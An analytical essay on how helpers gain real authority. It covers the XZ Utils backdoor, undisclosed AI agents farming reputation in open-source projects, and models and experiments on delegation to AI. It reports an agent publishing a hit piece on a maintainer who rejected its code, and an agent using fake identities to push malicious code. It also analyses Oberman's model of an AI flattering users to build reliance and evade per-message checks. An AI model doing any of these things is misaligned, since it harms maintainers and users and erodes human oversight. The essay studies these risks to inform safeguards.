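XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby, deciding which changes to accept and when to release new versions. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how he came to share that control with a contributor of unknown identity who used the name Jia Tan.

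Jia Tan sent a first small patch, or proposed change, on October 29, 2021, and a second a month later. More followed, and they look harmless even in retrospect. Collin accepted the first of them in February 2022.

The pressure began on April 22, when an account named Jigar Kumar complained that patches to the project waited for years. By then, Collin had accepted four patches from Jia Tan. On May 19, an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologized, wrote that his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar answered in June that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was a hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the work. On June 29, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically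 a co-maintainer already". The email addresses behind these complaints appear nowhere else on the internet, so the accounts were probably fakes created to push Collin into sharing control.

By September, Jia Tan was posting the plans for the next release. The formal rights came afterward:

| Date | What Jia Tan had gained |
|---|---|
| October 28, 2022 | Membership in the project's organization on GitHub, the site that hosts its code |
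| November 30, 2022 | A share of the address for bug reports, and a listing as a maintainer |
| December 30, 2022 | Commit rights, meaning the ability to change the code directly (first visible use) |
| March 18, 2023 | Release rights (first version published) |
| January 19, 2024 | Control of the project's web page |

On February 24, 2024, about 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan published a version with hidden code that would have let an attacker run commands on affected computers. Collin evidently suspected nothing, since on March 20 he proposed listing Jia Tan beside himself as a maintainer of the compression code in the Linux kernel. Eight days later, the developer Andres Freund privately warned the Linux distributors, and the next day he announced his discovery publicly. By then the code had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

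It is hard to say how much the pressure contributed. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan less than a month after the first complaint, but the reason he gave was help Jia Tan had provided off the mailing list, and that correspondence is not public. The complaints would probably have achieved little without a willing helper, and the help might have been enough on its own.

### Knowledge, trust and formal rights

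Childs had influence because he alone held knowledge that the city needed. Collin, by contrast, came to depend on Jia Tan for lack of time, and his dependence grew because the help was real. Jia Tan withheld nothing that Collin needed to run the project, and Collin could have declined the help at any time, but he would then have been alone again with a backlog he could not clear.

In the XZ case, each formal right confirmed influence that Jia Tan already had. The San Francisco case fits this pattern less well, because Childs had administrative rights from the start as part of his job. As his influence grew, managers made a series of concessions. They agreed to disable password recovery, and after Childs balked at the background check required for police network work, they let Ybanez escort him on that work. In both cases, someone who reviewed only the list of permissions would have noticed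 the growth in influence late or not at all.

People know about these cases because they ended badly, which limits what can be learned from them. Most indispensable administrators and helpful contributors do no harm. At Childs's trial, the jury heard that fewer than one in a thousand Cisco networks worldwide had needed such an intervention. This figure doesn't measure the risk of having a sole administrator, because nobody counted the networks that had one and never got into trouble. Nobody has counted the volunteers who helped a tired maintainer, received commit rights and went on fixing bugs for years, either.

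Childs and Jia Tan, who may have been more than one person, also acted deliberately. Childs blocked ways to get into the network without him, and Jia Tan hid an attack in XZ. Some of the danger would have remained without that intent. If Childs had honestly believed that one administrator was safest and had then fallen seriously ill, the city would have faced much the same lockout, with nobody to ask. Without the hidden code, though, the XZ case would have ended well, with an overworked maintainer finally getting help, even though the first two years would have looked the same to Collin.

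### AI agents as open-source contributors

An AI agent can offer the same kind of help as Jia Tan, and much faster. On GitHub, an outsider proposes a change by opening a pull request, which someone with the right to merge it accepts or closes. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) describes an account called Kai Gritun, created on February 1, 2026. Within days it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 code repositories, and 22 projects had accepted a total of 23 changes. Its GitHub profile did not identify it as an AI agent. The developer Nolan Lawson discovered that it was one only because it emailed him to offer its services, citing its accepted work elsewhere. The account also advertised paid help with OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent.

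Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, called this "reputation farming" and warned that an attacker could now build in days the trust that took Jia Tan years. The changes were harmless and had passed human review. The evidence does not fully support Socket's comparison. Jia Tan won one person's confidence through long cooperation, while Kai Gritun had about one accepted change per project. CSO Online does not report that any project gave the account commit or release rights. The account had gained a list of well-known projects it could show the next maintainer.

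Other agents have contributed openly. In *First Commits*, a post published on February 18, 2026, the AI agent of the bcachefs file-system project reported making three changes, about 900 lines of code, under its own name and email address. The project's maintainer, who had reviewed the changes, knew they came from an AI agent and could take that into account when judging its record.

Agents have also pressured maintainers, but failed in the two best-documented cases. In February, a volunteer for the Python plotting library matplotlib closed an agent's pull request under a rule requiring a human to understand and take responsibility for any new code. The agent then published an attack on his character, as he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). In July, an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute used fake identities to press a real maintainer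 to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* cautions that the institute had switched off safeguards and allowed internet access, and that it does not yet know to what extent the agent believed the situation was fictional. Unlike Jia Tan, neither agent had first made itself useful to the maintainer.

Larger samples suggest that whether a change is merged depends heavily on who submits it and what rights they have. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests in five repositories, where nearly all the agent pull requests came from a coding agent called Devin. Projects merged 41% of the agent pull requests and 80% of the human ones. Among those a reviewer had approved, the rates were nearly equal, at 95% and 96%. Much of the overall difference came from people who could merge their own work without approval. In the airbyte repository, people merged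 their own pull requests in 136 of the 145 cases where nobody else had approved them, while only 8 of 97 unapproved agent pull requests were merged. When the person operating an agent had merge rights, the agent's fixes fared about as well as a maintainer's own.

An agent can benefit from the reputation of the person who runs it. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) suggests that a contributor's reputation affects how agent-written changes fare, much as it does for human-written ones. Disclosure may matter too. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of code that sets up computing infrastructure, found that projects merged pull requests from openly identified agents less often than those from humans, but did not merge undisclosed agents' pull requests less often. Reviewers may look harder at work they know to be an agent's, or developers may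 supervise the disclosed agents less. If the first explanation is right, agents can get changes accepted more easily when reviewers do not know they are agents.

Some of the code that agents submit gets little review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that projects merged 9.6% of agent pull requests within two minutes and without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. Someone may have checked the code before opening the request, so 9.6% is an upper limit on the share merged this way without anyone reading the code. Even a recorded review may not involve a person. *Merged, Not Measured* found 162 agent pull requests in the crewAI repository whose only outside comment was an automated review posted from a maintainer's account.

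### How maintainers have responded

Maintainers have mostly been reacting to the volume of AI submissions. Axios reported in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that agents were flooding volunteers with poor security reports when many could already barely keep up. Being overstretched in this way had made Collin receptive to help. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number of low-quality AI submissions flagged by maintainers peaked in May 2026. Projects rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days, so they took up maintainers' time but earned their senders little trust.

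*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a survey of AI policies in popular projects, found that 13.8%, including Bitcoin and the code editor Zed, ban agents that work without supervision. These bans are hard to enforce against an agent that does not identify itself, and Vanderose found that contributors had disclosed AI use in only 14% of the flagged cases.

GitHub has also given maintainers new controls. According to *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers have been able to restrict who may open pull requests since February 13, 2026, and to limit how many an outsider may have open since June 17. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) objects that such controls reduce volume but do not settle whom to trust, since the malicious XZ releases came from an account that the project already trusted. The controls might have slowed Jia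 Tan in 2021 but would have done nothing by 2023. Chiang argues that projects lack reviewers and careful management of permissions.

As agents improve, maintainers will find it harder to avoid deciding how far to trust them. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal software now involve AI. He found that early AI fixes were not worth merging, but that over the past year they have mostly come close to what was needed. A maintainer with that experience has good reason to accept more of them, and perhaps to review them faster.

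MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that two other projects, Flue and tldraw, refuse outside pull requests and that their maintainers have their own agents write the changes instead. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI software, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests by late June, and its maintainers also turned to agents. In a typical arrangement, agents sort incoming requests, reproduce bugs, and write and review fixes, and a person merges the result. The maintainers know whose agents these are and can switch them off, which Collin could not do with Jia Tan. But they see the project's problems largely as the agents have sorted them, and they depend on the agents to keep the backlog from coming back.

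## Mathematical models of delegated decisions and growing reliance

Case reports can't isolate what makes someone lose control over decisions, because too much changes at once. Collin was overstretched, for example, and Jia Tan was both helpful and dishonest. In a mathematical model, a researcher can change one condition and hold the others fixed, although the results are only as reliable as the assumptions. Aghion and Tirole's model shows how a subordinate can end up making most decisions even though nobody's rights change and everyone acts sensibly. A 2026 model by Adam Oberman of McGill University adds habits that build up over time and an adviser that gains from encouraging them.

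### How real authority grows while rights stay the same

Aghion and Tirole consider a superior and a subordinate, whom economists call the principal and the agent. The two must choose one project from several that look alike at first, and the principal has formal authority over the choice. Each investigates and learns either everything about the projects or nothing. The principal becomes informed with probability E and the agent with probability e.

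If the principal is informed, she picks her favorite project, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favorite and she approves it. If neither is informed, they do nothing, because some projects are so bad that a blind choice would be worse than none. The agent therefore has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability

(1 − E)e

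The manager approves the agent's proposal because she gains from it on average. Her own preferred project earns her B, and his earns her αB on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. In the simplest version, α is the chance that both prefer the same project. For an AI agent that checks invoices, e is the share of invoices for which it has worked out what to do, and α is the chance that it recommends what the manager would have chosen if she had known everything.

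Investigating takes effort. Aghion and Tirole allow for many kinds of cost, but a convenient one is E²/2, which makes each further increase in E more expensive than the last. The principal's expected payoff is then

EB + (1 − E)eαB − E²/2

The first term is what she earns when she is informed, the second is what she earns by approving the agent's proposals, and the third is the cost of checking. If she raises E slightly, she gains B in those extra cases but gives up the eαB that she would have earned by simply approving. She should keep raising E until this net gain, (1 − αe)B, equals the extra cost, which is E. With B = 1, this gives

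E = 1 − αe

The better the agent is, and the more his interests match hers, the less she should check. Suppose that α is 0.9 and the agent improves so that he is informed 95% of the time instead of 50%:

| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal is informed and decides | 55% | 14.5% |
| Agent's proposal decides | 22.5% | 81% |
| Neither is informed, so nothing happens | 22.5% | 4% |
| Principal's expected payoff | 0.60 | 0.87 |

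The agent's real authority rises from less than a quarter of decisions to about four-fifths, although the principal can still overrule any of them. It grows faster than the agent's ability because the agent is informed more often and the principal also checks less. Substituting E = 1 − αe into the expression for real authority, (1 − E)e, gives αe², so doubling e quadruples the agent's real authority.

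The principal also gains from the change because far fewer decisions go unmade, although the share in which she approves the agent's favorite when she would have preferred another project rises from about 2% to 8%. The agent's growing real authority is therefore not a sign that something has gone wrong. The risk is that the principal misjudges α or e. She can learn that the agent has become worse only by checking, and she now checks about one decision in seven.

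Counting how often she overrules the agent would not reveal the change either. She overrules him only when both are informed and they disagree, and the share of decisions where this happens falls from 2.8% to 1.4%. Aghion and Tirole suggest such counts as one way to measure real authority, but warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect a superior to reject.

Ordinary working conditions can shift more control to the agents. If the principal supervises five such agents and the burden of checking depends on her total effort, she should be informed about only 11% of each agent's decisions when e is 0.5, and each agent's real authority doubles to about 44%. Adding a second approver may not help. If two principals share the benefit equally, each gains less from checking and can hope that the other will do it. In this example, there is a 38% chance that at least one of them is informed,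 compared with 55% for a single principal. Aghion and Tirole note that this can reverse if the burden of checking rises steeply enough, because two people who each check a little can then cover more than one who checks a lot.

Deadlines have a similar effect. In another version of the model, the principal investigates only after the agent proposes a project, which earns nothing while she investigates. If α is 0.9 and an investigation takes a day on average, she should immediately approve any project that will stay useful for less than nine days, because the income lost by waiting outweighs the small chance of finding something better.

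### What changes when the agent is an AI

Part of Aghion and Tirole's reasoning depends on the agent being a person. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so a superior may benefit from being too busy to interfere. Aghion and Tirole conclude that firms do best when superiors are somewhat overloaded. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an AI has no significant effort costs once developers have built it. An AI agent doesn't need to be left alone to stay motivated, so light supervision loses this benefit.

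Giving an AI authority can reduce a human employee's motivation. Athey and colleagues model a firm that gives decision authority to either an AI or a human employee. The more often the AI finds the answer, the less reason the employee has to look for one, and she may "fall asleep at the wheel". In one of their examples, a firm whose employee shares its interests to a degree of 0.9 gains from giving an AI authority only if the AI finds the answer in more than about 89% of cases. Below that, the firm loses more from the employee's reduced effort than it gains from the AI. The example is extreme because the employee would always find the answer if she worked alone, but it shows how a fairly good AI could leave a firm worse off.

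An employee may also have less reason to check an AI's work than her employer would like. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. Checking helps only if the AI has made a mistake, so it becomes less valuable as the AI's error rate falls, but it takes the same effort. With the paper's illustrative payoffs and a value of 0.5 for both of the worker's skill parameters, she stops checking once the error rate falls to 12.5%. Her employer loses more from a failure and bears only part of the burden of her effort, so it would want some checking until the error rate fell to 1.6%. Between those two rates, a sensible worker never checks, which leaves her employer worse off.

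This change can also be sudden. In the main version of the model, a worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing, so a small improvement in the AI can lead her to switch from doing all the work herself to delegating all of it.

Two of Aghion and Tirole's assumptions look optimistic for AI agents. The first is that an uninformed agent admits it and proposes nothing. If an AI agent instead drafts a confident memo about every invoice, the manager can't tell which memos rest on knowledge, and may assume that the agent knows the answer as often as it makes a proposal. The second is that an informed agent's proposal never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. Following a recommendation to pay a fraudulent invoice does leave the principal worse off, so blind approval makes less sense where such mistakes are likely.

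### Real authority through the choice of options

The cases so far assume that the principal knows about either all the projects or none. In practice, a manager usually reads the agent's memo and can judge much of what it contains, a case that Aghion and Tirole's model also covers. An informed agent decides which projects to tell the principal about, so he describes only his favorite. Even if she can verify everything he says about it, she approves it because she doesn't know the alternatives. A manager can therefore check every figure in a memo, find no mistakes, and still leave the agent with real authority through option-setting.

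In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that support management decisions, and argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. Suppose a firm could buy from 20 suppliers and its agent lists three. The manager chooses freely among the three, but the agent has already eliminated the other 17. She saves time and loses nothing if the agent used the criteria she would have used, but she may never find out if it instead left out every supplier without an English website.

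The developers of the AI model Atria Dawn did much of their work with AI agents and recorded who proposed and who selected the options. *Atria Dawn* (2026) analyzed 769 task records from 56 people. An AI proposed the option and a human selected it in 55.4% of decisions about methods and parameters, and humans made the final choice in 85.5% of these decisions. The paper takes this as evidence that relying on AI did not mean giving up final decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, however, the share of final choices measures formal authority. It doesn't show whether the researchers knew of good methods that the AI had left out.

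The paper also contains evidence that people limited the AI's influence. AI proposed only 16.9% of the goals, and most of its proposals were variations within a direction that a researcher had already set. But the median number of actions that agents took for each human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 in four weeks, so each human decision rested on more work that nobody had inspected closely. *Atria Dawn* warns that people could end up as reviewers "who can only say 'yes'".

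The vendor may influence the options as well. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, in which a vendor adjusts a model toward values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. It also ranked a firm's stakeholders differently. A firm can adjust its instructions to the agent, but Park argues that the firm can't undo priorities the vendor trained into the model.

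A manager can use her formal authority to regain some control. Aghion and Tirole observe that if one of the projects would harm the principal, she can refuse to approve any project until the agent has given her the information that rules out the harmful one. A finance manager could require the agent to list in each memo the alternatives it rejected and why. This works best for alternatives she can describe in advance, since she can't ask about a supplier she has never heard of.

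### Oberman's model of growing reliance

The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model forms no habits, so if e fell from 0.95 back to 0.5 and she knew it, she would immediately return to checking 55% of decisions. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) treats reliance as building up with use and asks whether an AI that can only give advice is safe because people are free to ignore it.

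In each round of his model, a person follows the AI's advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance, ε, changes from one round to the next according to

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

Here, t counts the rounds, δ is the fraction of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the AI's latest message builds reliance. The message acts only on 1 − ε(t), the share of decisions in which she does not yet follow the advice, so growth slows as reliance approaches 1. For example, if ε is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, then 0.19 of the old reliance remains and the message adds 0.08, for a total of 0.27. If the AI kept sending such messages, her reliance would level off at η/(η + δ), or two-thirds.

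The AI can either answer as helpfully as possible, which in this model builds no reliance, or cultivate reliance with a message that is engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. Its reward is the user's approval. Cultivating reliance lowers that approval by c now, but reliant users second-guess the AI less and so approve of its later answers more. Oberman writes this bonus as αε, where α is the extra approval that comes with reliance. In Aghion and Tirole's model, α instead stands for shared interests.

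Cultivating is therefore an investment, and whether it pays depends on the AI's patience. The discount factor γ measures patience: if γ is 0.95, approval in the next round is worth 95% as much to the AI as approval now. Starting from no reliance, one cultivating message raises approval by αη in the next round and by slightly less in each round after that, as the reliance fades. The total is worth more than c if γ is above

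c/(αη + c(1 − δ))

Oberman's main example sets α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, so reliance never fades. The threshold discount factor is then 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909, so an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 is patient enough to cultivate reliance. One message lowers its payoff by 0.1 when sent and raises it by 0.01 in every later round, and those later gains total 0.19 after discounting.

Regular resets of the relationship give the AI less time to make up for what it loses by cultivating reliance. In a session of 15 rounds, a message that cultivates reliance, sent in the first round, gains the AI about 0.097 over the remaining 14 rounds, slightly less than the AI loses by sending it. In a session of 16 rounds, the gain is about 0.102, which is more than the loss. One extra round therefore changes the AI's best policy from always answering helpfully to cultivating reliance, even though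 its goals are the same.

Without resets, the AI cultivates at first and then stops. Each cultivating message adds less reliance than the one before because there are fewer decisions left in which the person doesn't already follow the AI's advice. At reliance ε, a message is worth 0.19(1 − ε) to the AI, which falls to the 0.1 it loses by sending the message when ε is about 0.47. The AI reaches this point after 64 rounds and answers helpfully from then on, but the person now follows its advice in nearly half of her decisions. A more patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.99, would cultivate for 229 rounds and stop at a reliance of about 0.90.

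These results are sensitive to how quickly reliance fades. If 5% of reliance faded each round, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would never cultivate. The example shows that such an incentive is possible, but how common it is remains unknown because nobody has measured δ for managers who use AI agents.

### Deployment checks, caps and memory resets

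A test before deployment can miss influence that an agent gains later. In Oberman's example, such a test would correctly find that reliance is zero, and a firm might conclude that the agent is safe because employees ignore bad advice, but the agent's later messages raise reliance to 0.47. Checking each message separately would not catch this, because no single message can shift the person's behavior by more than her current reliance allows, and so every message passes a test that uses this as its limit. A message can also build reliance while recommending what she would have done anyway, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with it.

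Oberman proves that a certificate based on reliance at deployment cannot guarantee a useful limit on later loss unless it also accounts for how long the relationship will last. His proof does not cover repeated tests by a firm, which could detect growing reliance if they measured it directly.

Oberman defines the loss as a fall in what the person can guarantee for herself, whatever the AI tells her. If an AI always recommends what she would have chosen, her results are as good as ever. But if she follows 47% of its advice without thinking, a change in the advice would leave her unprotected in those decisions. Like Emerson's account of power, this definition includes what the stronger party could do, even if it never does it. Oberman also avoids assuming which goals AIs are likely to have, a disputed step in earlier theorems about power-seeking.

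A cap keeps reliance at or below a fixed level that the AI's messages cannot change. A firm could create one by having people decide 30% of invoices without seeing the agent's recommendation, which would keep reliance at or below 0.7. In Oberman's example, the share of value that the person can lose in each round is no greater than the cap. His general guarantee is much weaker because one bad decision can affect many later ones. With a discount factor of 0.95, the guarantee is useful only if the cap is below 5%, which would rule out most of the benefit of having an agent. A cap also leaves the AI with a reason to cultivate reliance up to the limit.

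In the model, a memory reset returns reliance to a starting level at regular intervals. If that level is zero and the intervals are short enough, the AI never gains by cultivating reliance. But a reset does not limit how much influence the AI can gain between resets, and it erases the knowledge that makes a long-serving agent useful to the firm. Resetting reliance is also harder in practice than in the model, because reliance is the person's habit and remains when the agent's memory is erased. A manager who has stopped reading invoices won't start again just because an administrator has erased the agent's notes. Oberman allows for this by letting a trusting user begin each session with some reliance, in which case the reset protects her less. In a firm, resetting a manager's reliance might require a new manager or a period without the agent.

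Neither safeguard reverses decisions that people have already made. Oberman illustrates this with a world that has one good state and one inescapable bad state. If an AI always pushes toward the bad state and a cap holds reliance at 5%, the chance of ending up there within 50 rounds is still 92%. Organizations also make decisions that are hard to reverse. If an invoice agent's holds drive a small supplier out of business, capping the agent's influence will not bring the supplier back.

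### How well the assumptions fit a workplace

The AI in Oberman's model cultivates reliance only because its reward depends on approval and reliant users approve more. He assumes that reliance increases approval and does not measure it. A firm could train its invoice agent on whether payments later proved correct, which would remove the incentive to cultivate reliance if reliance did not affect that measure. Even an agent trained on approval might lack this incentive if its developers reward each answer separately, because it would gain nothing by giving up approval now for more approval 20 rounds later.

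The assumption that helpful answers build no reliance is also doubtful, because people come to rely on good answers. Relaxing it makes the model more relevant to ordinary agents. If each helpful answer had the same η of 0.01, reliance would reach 0.47 after 64 rounds and keep rising, because the AI would not have to decide whether to invest in reliance. Oberman's equation can therefore describe reliance that grows from habit alone. His patience threshold matters only if the AI gives up some immediate approval to build reliance.

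Some evidence suggests that flattery makes people more inclined to seek an AI's advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks or used no AI. People generally preferred to seek advice from close friends and family rather than AI, but the flattering AI narrowed this gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one, a small effect. The change appeared early and lasted all three weeks, and it was linked more to feeling understood than to feeling more certain. This result supports the idea that some messages build reliance more than others. But the experiment measured people's stated inclinations about personal advice, so it is weak evidence of how often a manager would approve a memo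 without reading it.

People in Oberman's model either follow the advice or ignore it. A real manager may read a memo recommending payment, notice a fact in it, and decide to call the supplier instead. Oberman leaves this response out and notes that his limits on the loss still hold for someone who can use the information, since she can always ignore it. This argument assumes that she uses the information well. If the memo leaves out the fact that matters, she may form her own judgment and still reach the conclusion that the agent's choice of facts led her to. Option-setting works largely through such judgments, which the model omits, so ε could be low for a manager whom the agent influences a great deal.

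Reliance in Oberman's model also does not respond to the quality of the advice. He chose this to study the worst case, but people do learn from results. *When not to help* (2025) proposes a model in which a person's willingness to follow an AI rises when its advice corrects a mistake she would have made and falls when it tells her what she already knew. She also becomes more willing to follow it after ignoring its advice and making a mistake. In this model, an agent that comments on every invoice could lose an expert's attention, while a beginner would come to rely on it more. Reliance would then depend on how useful the advice is to the person and would not necessarily grow over time.

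Learning from results does not always protect people, because their own skills can change. Oberman holds a person's unaided ability fixed and acknowledges that neither a cap nor a reset would restore lost skill. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, instead model a person who delegates more whenever the AI outperforms her and whose skill fades when she doesn't practice. Depending on where they start, people end up either fully skilled and working alone or unskilled and delegating everything. With the paper's default settings, someone who starts out exactly as skilled as the AI regains full skill if she initially delegates less than a third of her work and loses it if she delegates more. A better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to lost skill. The outcomes are this extreme partly because the model is simple, and Huang and Vishnoi did not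 intend it as a forecast. But it shows how someone could respond correctly to results at every step and still lose the ability to work without the AI.

A firm also contains many people who watch one another. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly chose between solving a task alone, accepting an AI's answer unchecked and verifying it. Biswas measured overreliance as unchecked use of the AI, weighted by how wrong its answers were. Letting people learn from one another's experience brought their opinions of the AI closer together but left average overreliance at about 0.30. When the model also made accepting answers unchecked more attractive to people who saw colleagues doing it, average overreliance rose to about 0.51.

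If real offices work this way, a manager's reliance depends partly on what her colleagues do, and a safeguard designed for one manager at a time would not account for this. Biswas found that making verification visible to colleagues could reverse the rise. A firm could try this by showing on each approved invoice who had compared it with the purchase order. Oberman accepts that his guarantees cover a single relationship and that a cap may weaken if the people who enforce it also come to rely on AI. Those people probably use the agent themselves.

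## Experiments on how carefully people check an agent's work

In the model by Huang and colleagues, a sensible worker stops checking an AI's output once its error rate is low enough. To test whether real people do the same, experimenters can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in a piece of work and see whether a reviewer catches them. In 2026, one team had managers review documents with seeded errors, and Anthropic planted dangerous commands among a coding agent's requests.

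### Managers and the "AI employee" label

Wiles and colleagues tested whether calling an AI an employee changes how carefully people check its work. In January 2026, they surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% worked at organizations that list AI agents on their organizational charts, and 31% had leaders who present AI as an employee or teammate. For the experiment, 857 of the managers returned, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

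Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. Those in human resources read job descriptions, and those in finance read budgets. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, which contained errors, but the experiment randomly varied who had supposedly written them. One group read that they themselves had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's organizational chart. The third read the same about Alex, a human employee.

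The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision. Recall is the share of the seeded errors that the manager flagged, and precision is the share of her flags that marked real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly. Her precision is 0.70, her recall is 0.35, and her F1 score is 0.47. She could not get a high score by flagging everything, which would lower her precision, or by flagging only the one error she was sure of, which would lower her recall.

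Across all 813 managers, the label made no clear difference. The average F1 score was 0.48 when managers thought they were checking a tool's output and 0.003 lower when they thought an AI employee had written it. The estimate is precise enough to make an average drop of more than about 0.04 unlikely. The label also made little difference to how likely managers were to ask for further review or how much responsibility they took for the documents. Managers missed most of the errors under every label, and those in the AI tool group caught 41% on average.

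The results were different among managers whose organizations already list AI agents on their charts:

| | All managers: AI tool label | Change with AI employee label | Managers whose firms list agents: AI tool label | Change with AI employee label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for further review | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |
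| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

When asking for another reviewer had no effect on rewards, 98% of the AI tool group wanted one. Wiles and colleagues therefore also asked a version of the question in which managers who requested review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. The figures for further review come from this version. For the responsibility figures, managers divided 100 points among themselves, their team, their organization's leaders and the AI. Even in firms that list agents, managers who thought an AI employee had written the documents assigned themselves the largest share, about 42%.

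The weaker checking does not seem to come merely from having a subordinate. In the same firms, managers who thought the human Alex had written the documents scored slightly higher than the AI tool group and asked for less further review, although these differences may be chance. This comparison also helps with a flaw in the design. The AI tool text said the manager had started using the tool recently, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and longer acquaintance might justify lighter checking. Alex had also been there for six months, and managers did not check his work less.

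About four in ten managers in the AI tool group recommended letting such an assistant make at least some decisions on its own. The AI employee label did not clearly change managers' willingness to give the AI this formal authority, even in firms that list agents, where they checked the agent's work less.

### How much the subgroup result can support

The comparison between labels within the subgroup is still a proper experiment, because managers were randomly assigned a label. But whether they worked in a firm that lists agents on its chart was not random. These firms tend to be larger, and their managers are more often lower-level and more often have supervisors who encourage them to use AI. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or firm size could explain the pattern, and none reproduced it. Some unmeasured difference could still be responsible. For example,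 managers in these firms may also routinely delegate work.

The subgroup is also small. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, only about 60 were assigned to each label, and the 22-point increase in requests for review amounts to about 14 people. That increase is still the strongest of the results. The evidence that the label affected accuracy more in these firms than elsewhere is weaker, but statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The equivalent results for responsibility are significant only at the 10% level.

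Splitting a sample in many ways will produce some large differences by chance, so it matters whether researchers planned the split in advance. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for review among the outcomes but does not mention organizational charts. The full analysis plan is not public. The writer Ragnar Heil, who in November 2026 summarized the newest version of the paper by Wiles and colleagues, notes that this split was not their primary planned one. The result is therefore a good reason to run a larger experiment in firms that list agents on their organizational charts, but it does not establish how managers in such firms generally behave.

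Later versions use the same experiment, so they add no independent evidence. The newest one reports that the subgroup detected 17% fewer errors and gives the same figures for further review and responsibility. Public accounts have often left out the subgroup, although the label made no measurable difference to how many errors managers caught in most of the firms surveyed. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarizes an article by three of the paper's authors and a colleague, states that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. Fortune (2026) and O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, also presented the effect as applying to managers in general.

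### Dangerous commands in coding sessions

Wiles and colleagues gave their managers one short task, but people who work with a coding agent may have to approve dozens of its actions in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how this affects their attention. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before it runs a command, and the user approves or refuses.

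Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and worked as well in long sessions as in short ones.

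In this experiment, the testers would have added little to the automated check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in an article explaining why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated might also be more careful than usual, so it is hard to say which way the 13.6% is biased.

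It is also unclear whether repetition caused the decline over a session. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest, and they might have missed it at the start too. A trial that randomly placed the command at the fifth or the fiftieth prompt would separate the effect of repetition from differences between testers.

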